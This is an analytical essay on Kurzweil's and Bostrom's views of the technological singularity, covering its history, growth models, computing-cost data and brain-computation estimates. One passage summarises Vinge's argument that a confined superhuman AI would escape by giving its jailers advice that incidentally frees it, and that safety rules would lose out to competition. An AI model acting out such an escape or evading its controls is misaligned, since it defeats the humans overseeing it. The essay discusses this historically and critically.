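# Kurzweil and Bostrom on the singularity

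## What "the singularity" means, and who Kurzweil and Bostrom are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence, or human intelligence enhanced by machines, changes human life in unpredictable ways. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, have both written about it since the 1990s or earlier. Readers usually encounter them as opposites, with Kurzweil optimistically predicting dates and Bostrom warning of extinction. They do disagree on large questions, but some of the apparent disagreement arises because they mean different things by "singularity", a word Bostrom has stopped using.

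Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though authors define it differently. *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a popular essay that did much to link Kurzweil with Bostrom, defines it as a machine at least as capable as a human across the board. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes general intelligence as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan in many domains, but the expert surveys it reports use a more practical test, whether a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. A machine might pass one of these tests years before another, so a predicted date for "human-level AI" means little unless its author specifies the test.

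Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician, had known von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, for twenty-five years. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam gives the conversation one sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines. He paraphrases it without giving a date or saying which of them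 chose the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, as 1/x does at zero, so the word would have come easily to either man.

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us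 how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The condition about docility now reads like an early statement of the alignment problem. But Good opened the paper with the opposite worry, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the rest is about how a brain might store and recall meaning, because he thought a designer would first have to understand human thought better.

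Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which seems too strong. His steps show that the machine could improve on its designers' work, but not how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would level off at twice the first gain, and there would be no explosion. In much of his later work on the speed of the transition, Bostrom tries to supply these missing quantities.

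Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, made "the singularity" the name of a predicted event. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his first published piece on the subject as appearing in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, but the text people cite is his essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In it, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw several ways it could come about: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent; a large network, together with its users, could "wake up"; people could become so closely linked to computers that they counted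 as superhuman; or biologists could improve the human brain.

Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also thought that Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

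Two of the essay's arguments anticipate Bostrom and Kurzweil respectively. The first, about control, compares a confined superhuman machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and can only send them advice. Vinge argued that the prisoner, with years of his own time to think, would find some helpful suggestion that incidentally set him free, so locking up such a machine would not work for long. Building rules into its mind would not work either, he argued, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He thought human extinction was one possible result, and was not sure it was the most frightening one.

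Vinge also thought that "intelligence amplification", by which he meant making humans cleverer through networks and interfaces, was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He did not claim that this approach was safe, but it leads to a singularity in which people take part, which is close to what Kurzweil expects.

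Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster. A "strongly" superhuman mind thinks in ways that humans couldn't at any speed. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might go through a thousand years of a dog's life without reaching any human insight. Urban later made the same point with a chimpanzee, whose brain, even running several thousand times faster, would still lack whatever lets people plan far ahead and reason abstractly.

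Vinge allowed that none of this might happen. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he described thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off and no machine would ever wake up.

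### Three meanings

Vinge's essay combines three ideas. He bases his dates for the singularity on a trend in hardware, takes its mechanism from Good, and uses the name because prediction fails at that point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2007 that such definitions conflict more than they support one another, and it helps to consider them separately.

One meaning of "the singularity" is steady acceleration, in which technology improves by a roughly constant proportion each year, so the absolute gains keep growing. If capability x grows at a rate proportional to itself, dx/dt = kx, then x = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. This curve is finite at every date and has no special point, so anyone who places the singularity in a given year on it has chosen a threshold, perhaps for good reasons. The loosest uses of the word have this meaning.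 Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded and whose course themes include "Leverage exponential technologies to solve global grand challenges". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity had arrived, while describing it as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point.

The singularity can also mean a horizon, a date or event past which forecasts fail. Vinge called it a point "where our models must be discarded". He first noticed it among science-fiction writers, who found that the prospect of superhuman minds kept them from writing plausible stories about the far future. A website that collects Kurzweil's writings includes Vinge's essay, with an introduction that explains the singularity in this sense. The idea is hard to apply strictly. Vinge says that our models fail, but he still reasons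 about the post-human world from the way people treat animals. It seems more defensible to make the weaker claim that the details become unpredictable but some general features do not.

Good's explosion is a feedback loop in which a system uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* describes an intelligence explosion as a hypothesised event in which an AI rapidly improves from a relatively modest level to a superhuman one. Such growth can be faster than exponential. If the proportional growth rate rises with the level already reached, say dx/dt = kx², then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which has a singularity in the mathematical sense because it runs to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). No physical machine could follow the curve all the way, and nobody knows whether real self-improvement would resemble this equation,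 the plain exponential, or a process that slows to a stop.

Each idea can be true without the others. Hardware could improve steadily for a century without any machine becoming able to redesign itself. A feedback loop could start after decades of stagnation, and Good's argument for it doesn't use a trend line. Acceleration and the horizon even conflict, because people trust a smooth curve for its ability to predict. A writer who extends one to mid-century and describes how people will live then is partly denying that the future becomes unpredictable.

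### Which meaning each man uses

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He derives both dates from an exponential trend that he calls the law of accelerating returns, but he uses "the singularity" to mean the merger of people with their machines more than a feature of the curve. As Urban summarises it, revolutions in biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI arrive together, machine parts gradually replace organs and extend the brain, and people end up entirely artificial.

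Bostrom avoids the word "singularity". His 2014 book opens with the history of economic growth, including the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies, and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom says he places little weight on this extrapolation and that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

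Bostrom names Vinge and Kurzweil as the people who popularised the idea of the singularity, then explains why he avoids the word. He says writers have used it confusedly in many different senses, and that it has picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Since most of these senses have nothing to do with his argument, he uses more precise terms. He keeps Good's loop, particularly the prospect that it ends in machine superintelligence. Machines would reach human level on the way, and he doubts that progress would even slow down there.

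Kurzweil's "singularity" and Bostrom's "superintelligence" are mostly different things. Kurzweil is describing a change in what people are, while Bostrom is describing the arrival of a new kind of agent, which may or may not have anything human about it.

### The inventor and the philosopher

Kurzweil began inventing as a teenager. Urban credits him with the first flatbed scanner, the first machine to scan print and read it aloud for blind people, a well-known music synthesizer and the first commercially marketed speech recognition with a large vocabulary. Google's co-founder Larry Page approached him in 2012, and he joined the company as a director of engineering. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil says he expects an AI to bring back his late father by combining DNA from the grave, the memories of people who knew him, and the fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills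 that Kurzweil keeps at home. Urban found everything from worship to contempt in what he read about Kurzweil.

Bostrom studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, took his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000 and spent most of his career at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. Much of his work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* profiled him at forty-two, after *Superintelligence* had made him famous, and quoted him comparing humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". According to the profile, he had joined the transhumanists two decades earlier. They look to technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Many of them were waiting for the singularity,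 and the same circles took up Kurzweil's books.

| Year | Author | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Kurzweil | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | The history and prospects of AI, with early forecasts |
| 1998 | Bostrom | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | When hardware and software might suffice |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 |
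| 2001 | Kurzweil | *The Law of Accelerating Returns* | Essay on exponential progress |
| 2003 | Bostrom | *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | What a superintelligence could do, and why its goals matter |
| 2003 | Bostrom | *Astronomical Waste* | The cost of delay set against the cost of extinction |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near* | The full case for 2029 and 2045 |
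| 2012 | Bostrom | *The Superintelligent Will* | How intelligence relates to goals |
| 2014 | Bostrom | *Superintelligence* | Routes to superintelligence, its dangers, and control |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | The same dates, reaffirmed |
| 2024 | Bostrom | *Deep Utopia* | What people would live for if all went well |
| 2026 | Bostrom | A paper on timing | How long to wait before building superintelligence |

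### How they became a pair

Tim Urban published his essay on his blog, *Wait But Why*, on 27 January 2015, the year after Bostrom's book came out. It spread quickly. Eight days later, Kottke (2015) recommended it to readers of his own blog in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter written nearly a decade later, uses Urban's scheme to illustrate the usual story about AI.

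Urban pictures humanity on a balance beam, with extinction on one side and a kind of immortality for the species on the other. He thinks superintelligence will probably knock us off to one side. He sorts expert opinion into camps and finds more than three quarters of the experts in two of them, Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue. The confident half of the essay covers Kurzweil's vision. Urban places Yudkowsky on Anxious Avenue and introduces Bostrom as one of the most prominent voices warning about the dangers.

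Urban thinks the outcome depends on who controls the new power and what motives it has. Kurzweil expects superintelligence to grow out of many separate efforts and become part of our bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". Bostrom compares the project to sparrows who decide to raise an owl chick so that it can protect them when it grows up, while a few of the flock ask whether this is wise. His comparison doesn't apply if humans merge with superintelligence as Kurzweil predicts, and Kurzweil's reassurance doesn't apply if the first superintelligence is a separate system. Vinge's essay already contained both possibilities. Urban sorts people into camps by mood, which somewhat obscures their different technical predictions.

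The balance beam comes from Bostrom, and Urban quotes him at length in the hopeful half of the essay on how a superintelligence could end disease and poverty and give people indefinite lifespans. Kurzweil has written about the dangers of these technologies since 2000, so "optimist" fits him only in part. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that he thought an extremely good or extremely bad outcome was somewhat more likely than one in between, and he argued in 2026 that much risk may be worth accepting, so he isn't simply a pessimist either.

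## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the trend behind his predicted dates with the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. He set it out with a small mathematical model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). There is good evidence that computing keeps getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate, but much weaker evidence that this speeds up everything else.

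### The argument

Kurzweil argues that technological progress accelerates through feedback, because people use the best tools they have to make better ones. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers that worked out many details of the next design. Kurzweil sees this as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks sped up in the same way. Primitive cells took billions of years to appear, but once DNA recorded what had worked, major new body plans took only tens of millions of years. He concludes that the rate of progress in any evolutionary process rises exponentially.

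A second loop involves money. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself goes up.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. He uses "paradigm" for one method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, and says that each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then levels off as the method runs out of potential. He argues that exponential growth continues because a new method takes over. He counts five paradigms in computing so far: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth.

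Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an essay selection for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, explains how such a handover works. As a method matures, research money flows to possible successors, and usually one of them is already doing some small job well. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum inside, and by then transistors had a strong niche in portable radios.

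This is a plausible account of how one technology replaced another four times, but it doesn't show that there will always be a successor. In 2001 Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. In a 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said the trend had continued, but his list of technologies still ended with integrated circuits. So the trend seems to have held up better than his forecast of which technology would sustain it.

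Critics also object that exponential growth runs out of resources, as rabbits did after they multiplied across Australia. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources with no near limit. Its own accumulated order supplies better tools, and the variety of its surroundings supplies new options. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but expects computing to stay well below that limit for at least a century. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) mostly criticizes the singularity hypothesis in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, but he supports Kurzweil on this point. He estimates that the energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, an early electronic computer that drew about 150 kilowatts.

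### The model

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. V is computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = C₂V. Substituting the first into the second gives

dW/dt = aW, where a = C₁C₂.

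This is the equation for steady acceleration from the previous section, so knowledge grows exponentially from its starting level, W₀. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so it grows exponentially too.

The result depends on the assumption that W grows at a rate exactly proportional to W. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so that dW/dt = a√W, then W = (√W₀ + at/2)², which keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. If dW/dt = aW², the runaway case from the previous section, W becomes infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth is the boundary between these two kinds of growth. Kurzweil doesn't measure W separately, so the data on computers can be used to test the shape of the curve but not this explanation of its cause.

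Kurzweil calls V = C₁W a conservative assumption because independent improvements multiply one another. A better circuit and a better processor design, for example, each raise V by some factor. That may be true of engineering, but a less conservative assumption changes the conclusion. If V were proportional to W², with everything else the same, V would reach infinity at a finite date. Nordhaus describes a similar problem in growth economics, where some models of invention yield growth rates that rise without limit. He writes that empirical economists have not taken that prospect seriously, partly because productivity growth has not accelerated and partly because such models leave out diminishing returns to research.

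Kurzweil then adds spending. Let N, the amount people spend on computing, grow as N₀eᵍᵗ, and let knowledge grow in proportion to the total computing this buys, so that dW/dt = C₂NV. Writing b for C₁C₂N₀, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(b/g)(eᵍᵗ − 1)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate is growing exponentially. The formula printed in the essay is slightly wrong. It multiplies two exponents that both contain t, so it reduces to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential. But the curve Kurzweil fits to the twentieth-century data is a double exponential. On that curve, the base-10 logarithm of calculations per second per $1,000 is 6 × 3.4ⁿ − 11, where n is the number of centuries since 1900. His forecast dates follow from this formula, including 2049 for the year when $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains together.

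None of these curves contains a mathematical singularity. For that, W would have to double infinitely many times in a finite period, as it does under the W² equation. There, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the waiting times shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 2. Under the plain exponential, every doubling takes the same time. Under the double exponential, the doublings get shorter, but eventually only like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity. W is therefore finite at every date on both curves.

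Kurzweil says that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", only growth so fast that it looks like a rupture to people with present-day brains. Reviewers often took him to mean something more abrupt. In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), the economist John Quiggin described the claim as a "fundamental, and almost instantaneous, change in what it means to be human". Kurzweil's model contains no such instant, so the date of 2045 depends on a threshold he chose.

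One passage in the essay goes further than the model. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster, and says that a year of their work would be like a millennium. The millennium reflects only their speed. If their greater intelligence also multiplied their output, progress would depend on both factors, which is roughly the W² case. So readers who expect an explosion have some basis for it in the essay, although not in its equations.

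### How fast computing has become cheaper

Kurzweil's price-performance series tracks how many calculations per second one constant dollar buys. In the interview, he said this rose from 0.000007 in 1939 to 135 billion for the latest machine. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but dividing the second number by the first gives about 19 quadrillion. The error matters little when growth is measured in doublings, since 19 quadrillion is 54 doublings and 75 quadrillion is 56.

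Kurzweil didn't say when the latest machine was built. He mentioned 81 years of growth, which would put it in 2020, but the interview took place in June 2024. The average doubling time is 18 to 19 months, depending on the date used. At that pace, a dollar buys 80 to 100 times as much computing after ten years. A 16-month doubling time would give about 180 times as much, and a 12-month doubling time about 1,000 times, so forecasters whose doubling times differ by a few months will make very different predictions for a couple of decades ahead.

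David Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's 2024 book for *The Spectator*, reports an intermediate figure of about 12 million computations per second per dollar in 2005. If his figure uses the same constant dollars, it divides the series into two periods.

| Period | Increase per dollar | Doublings | Average doubling time | Ten-year gain at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 to 2005 | 1.7 trillionfold | 41 | 19 to 20 months | about 70-fold |
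| 2005 to the latest machine | 11,000-fold | 13 to 14 | 13 to 17 months | 140- to 500-fold |
| Whole series | 19 quadrillionfold | 54 | 18 to 19 months | 80- to 100-fold |

The doubling time also depends on the choice of machine. For "today", Honigmann gives 48 billion computations per second per dollar, about a third of the figure Kurzweil quoted. Honigmann's figure implies twelve doublings since 2005, or one every 16 months if the machine dates from 2021.

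These numbers are a reasonable test of the 2001 essay, and the result is mixed. Kurzweil wrote that computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time of writing. His formula implies a doubling about every 12 months since 2005. The actual pace was slower. Growth since 2005 fell short of the formula by a factor of two if the latest machine dates from 2020, and by a factor of about forty if it dates from 2024.

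In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that the series is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time and simple exponential growth. In 2001 he had stressed that the same kind of graph was not straight, because the growth rate was itself growing. The two statements can't both be right, and the figures above lie somewhere between them. He has in effect dropped the second exponential without saying so. This does little harm to the claim that computing keeps getting cheaper, but it weakens the argument that the process reinforces itself more and more strongly.

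Nordhaus's independent series for 1940 to 2014 agrees well with Kurzweil's average. Nordhaus writes that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year, but this can't be literally right, because the total fall would be 24 powers of ten and his chart covers only 16. If he means that computing per dollar rose by 53% a year, which fits the chart, it doubled about every 20 months. He adds that individual chips may have sped up more slowly in the last decade of the series, but that parallel machines and better software seem to have made up for it. The figures here for the years since 2014 are Kurzweil's own.

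### Milestones and S-curves

The essay's boldest claims are about progress in general. Kurzweil says its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That total is a bit high, because he credits each decade with the rate it reaches at the end. If the rate doubles smoothly, a century adds up to about 15,000 years. The bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for a year of progress. Computing can be measured in calculations per second per dollar, but for everything else his 2005 book relies heavily on a chart of historical milestones, which crowd together toward the present.

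Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, compiled the data for that chart and later became one of Kurzweil's harshest critics. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) explains that he collected 302 milestones from about fifteen timelines, looked for dates where they clustered, and ended up with 28 "canonical" milestones. These run from the big bang to a milestone he dates to 1995, which combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

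He acknowledges weaknesses in the timelines. One came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar covered the whole span with dates.

To turn the list into a growth curve, Modis assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. He defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, which gives

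ΔC = I/ΔT,

where ΔC is the change, I is the constant importance and ΔT is the gap. A milestone whose successor comes after 50 years therefore counts for twice as much change as one whose successor comes after 100. This means the curve of accelerating change is only the list of shrinking gaps turned upside down. If people remember recent events better and so list more of them, the curve will rise steeply whatever actually happened. Modis raises this possibility himself. An acquaintance told him that he should have included Facebook, and he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years. If memory explains the pattern, a compiler in any century would have seen change accelerating towards his own time.

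An exponential fitted to the changes puts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with each gap a little under half the one before. As with the W² equation, gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite time. Modis calculates that by 2022 there would be a new milestone every six days, and infinite change less than a year later. Extended this way, the milestone data contain the mathematical singularity that the computing model lacks, more than twenty years before Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil doesn't extend them this way. He says the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives a gentler curve on which the gaps never shrink to zero.

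Modis prefers a logistic S-curve, which puts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078 and implies that the rate of change has already peaked. Modis (2024) reports in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that none of the five milestones due by 2021 on the exponential curve has appeared, and takes this as confirmation of the S-curve.

Modis's finding of no milestones since 1995 is strong evidence against the exponential extrapolation but not much evidence for the logistic S-curve. The two curves fit the data about equally well except at the most recent point, and in 2012 Modis called the case for preferring the logistic weak. The logistic's midpoint also falls almost exactly at the end of the data, so no observed point lies on the way down, and the predicted decline comes from the assumed shape. Whether anything since 1995 ranks with nuclear energy or the Internet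 is a matter of opinion. Someone who counts recent AI systems as a milestone would dispute Modis's total of zero, but the exponential would still be four milestones short.

Modis argues more generally that natural growth never stays exponential. On a logistic curve, growth depends on how much room is left: dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M), where M is the ceiling and α sets the steepness. While X is small, this is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When the logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, and the difference becomes obvious. At that point X can grow only about another sevenfold. From US oil production, transistors per chip and world population, Modis estimates that a trend begins to affect society seriously at 7 to 13% of its ceiling. He infers that the trends Kurzweil cites can grow at most another fourteenfold, too little to be alarming.

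Kurzweil answers this kind of objection by arguing that S-curves follow one another, and that the ultimate ceiling is too far away to matter before the singularity. Modis replies that a series of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves, until none were left.

Modis seems right that a larger S-curve must exist, and Kurzweil more or less concedes it. But data from the early part of a curve are very little help in locating its ceiling. In the 2012 chapter, the S-curve for world population levels off at no more than 10 billion when fitted to the twentieth century, but has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion when fitted to the past two thousand years. The fourteenfold limit also did badly. At the pace of recent decades, computing per dollar would have grown fourteenfold within about six years of Kurzweil's 2005 book,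 and by his figures it has grown about 11,000-fold.

### Whether cheaper computing speeds up the economy

Even if the price-performance curve continues, that doesn't mean the economy, or technology in general, will grow any faster. Kurzweil inadvertently illustrated this when he told Science Friday that US personal income per head is ten times what it was a century ago. That is growth of about 2.3% a year, over a period in which computing became many trillions of times cheaper.

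Nordhaus explains how both can be true. People need food as well as information, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far buyers switch towards something when it becomes relatively cheaper. If the relative price of information halves and the elasticity is 2, buyers use four times as much of it relative to other things and spend twice as much on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much and their relative spending falls by almost a third. In the first case the fast-improving input gradually comes to dominate the economy, while in the second it becomes too small a share of costs for further improvement to matter.

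Nordhaus built a growth model to simulate the first case. He held labour constant, let the productivity of information capital (computers, software and similar assets) rise by 10% a year, and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth appears to change little for decades, then rises steeply after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital. In the limit, where practically all production comes from capital, his equation has the same form as Kurzweil's second model, in which a stock grows in proportion to itself at a rate that an outside exponential keeps raising. Output therefore also stays finite at every date. Nordhaus places the economic singularity at the point where growth passes 20% a year.

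He then asked whether the US economy shows signs of heading that way, and found none in consumer spending. Across 89 categories between 1929 and 2012, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slows overall growth slightly. He noted that even a shift in spending toward those categories could not produce a singularity, because unlimited acceleration requires substitution in production. He proposed six tests for production.

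| Sign of an approaching singularity | US evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital taking a rising share of income | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
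| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has drifted down since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

Two of the six tests were positive, and Nordhaus calls both weak. He extended those two trends to the point where his model begins to take off, with capital at about 80% of the total. Both would take roughly a century or more to get there. He concluded that the singularity is not near.

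The negative productivity result is hard for Kurzweil to explain. If fifty-odd doublings of computing power had been speeding up technology in general, some sign of it should have appeared in the productivity figures by 2014. The sixth test was meant to check the usual explanation, that statisticians miss the benefits of digital goods. If businesses were getting far better computing than the statistics record, productivity should have grown faster in the industries that use computers, but it didn't.

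The forecast of a century or more is less secure, because it extends two trends in a straight line when the hypothesis being tested is that they will bend. In Nordhaus's own simulation, an observer in the early decades would have seen nothing unusual. He also says there is no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, and uses pilots to show why it might not. An airline that goes from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but when a drone flies with none, output per pilot has no limit. His data come from a period when computers mostly helped people do their jobs, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if cheap computing produced machines that could do those jobs alone.

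## From computing power to a machine as intelligent as a person

Kurzweil needed two more figures to predict from falling computing costs when AI would reach human level. The first was how much computing a brain does, which he calculated from measurements. The second was how long people would take to write software that uses the same amount of computing equally well. He estimated about ten years because he expected scientists to work out soon how the brain thinks, and this is the weaker half of his argument.

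### How much computing a brain does

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) starts with small parts of the nervous system whose work a computer program can reproduce. He takes the number of calculations per second the program needs and scales it up to the whole brain.

His first example comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who analysed the layer of the retina that processes images. This layer detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. After decades of building robot vision systems, Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons in this layer, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. The other estimates work similarly.

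| What the program reproduces | Calculations per second | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina | 10⁹ | 75,000 (weight) | about 10¹⁴ |
| Locating sounds by ear | 10¹¹ | 1,000 (number of neurons) | about 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10⁸ | 10 million (number of neurons) | about 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ calculations a second to be safe. He thinks this would be enough to match what people can do, but that copying a particular person's mind might require simulating every connection between neurons. He estimates that there are 10¹⁴ connections, each passing about 200 signals a second, and allows 1,000 calculations per signal, which comes to about 10¹⁹ calculations a second. Bostrom had used similar estimates in 1998.

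Kurzweil says the agreement between his three estimates supports the method. This is a weak check, because all three are based on parts of the brain that handle sensing or movement. All three also assume that the parts that handle language and planning need about as much computing per gram or per neuron as those do. If that assumption is wrong, all three estimates are wrong.

### How far an error moves the date

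Kurzweil argues that the exact amount of computing the brain needs hardly matters. If the brain needs F times more than he estimated, and computing per dollar doubles every T years, the hardware arrives T × log₂F years later than he predicted. Even a large error therefore delays it by only a few doublings.

Kurzweil's own figures for the delay are too small, however. They imply that computing per dollar doubles every eight to ten months, faster than over any long period in his data. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which makes the delays much longer.

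| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Doublings | Delay according to Kurzweil in 2005 | Delay at 16 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | not given | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 years | 13 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 15 years | 27 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 21 years | 40 years |

Kurzweil's 2005 chart showed that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He moved this up to about 2020 by assuming that people would use specialized chips and the idle time of computers on the Internet. He then added about a decade for the software, which put human-level AI around 2029. If matching the brain takes 100 times more than 10¹⁶, the slower doubling moves the hardware to 2029 and the software to 2039. If it takes 1,000 times more, the dates are 2033 and 2043.

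The hardware came later than Kurzweil expected. In 2024 he quoted 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That reaches the bottom of his range, but 10¹⁶ is about 74 times higher, which would take roughly eight more years to reach if computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months.

But human-level AI doesn't have to run on a $1,000 machine, and large computers reached these levels much earlier. In 2005 Kurzweil correctly predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ operations per second early in the following decade. In *A conversation on creating a mind*, a dialogue he evidently wrote around 2012, Kurzweil (2022) mentions an IBM machine of about that speed. By 2023, according to his latest book, a Google cloud system could perform 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, more than he estimated was needed to simulate every connection.

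By his estimate, the IBM machine had as much computing power as a brain, but it was nowhere near as intelligent as a person. This is consistent with Kurzweil, who had called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". It also means that errors in the brain estimate matter less than the table suggests, and that the date depends mostly on the software.

### Copying the brain's methods

Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means studying it to learn how it works. Evolution had already produced one intelligent system, and he thought the quickest way to build another was to copy the brain's principles.

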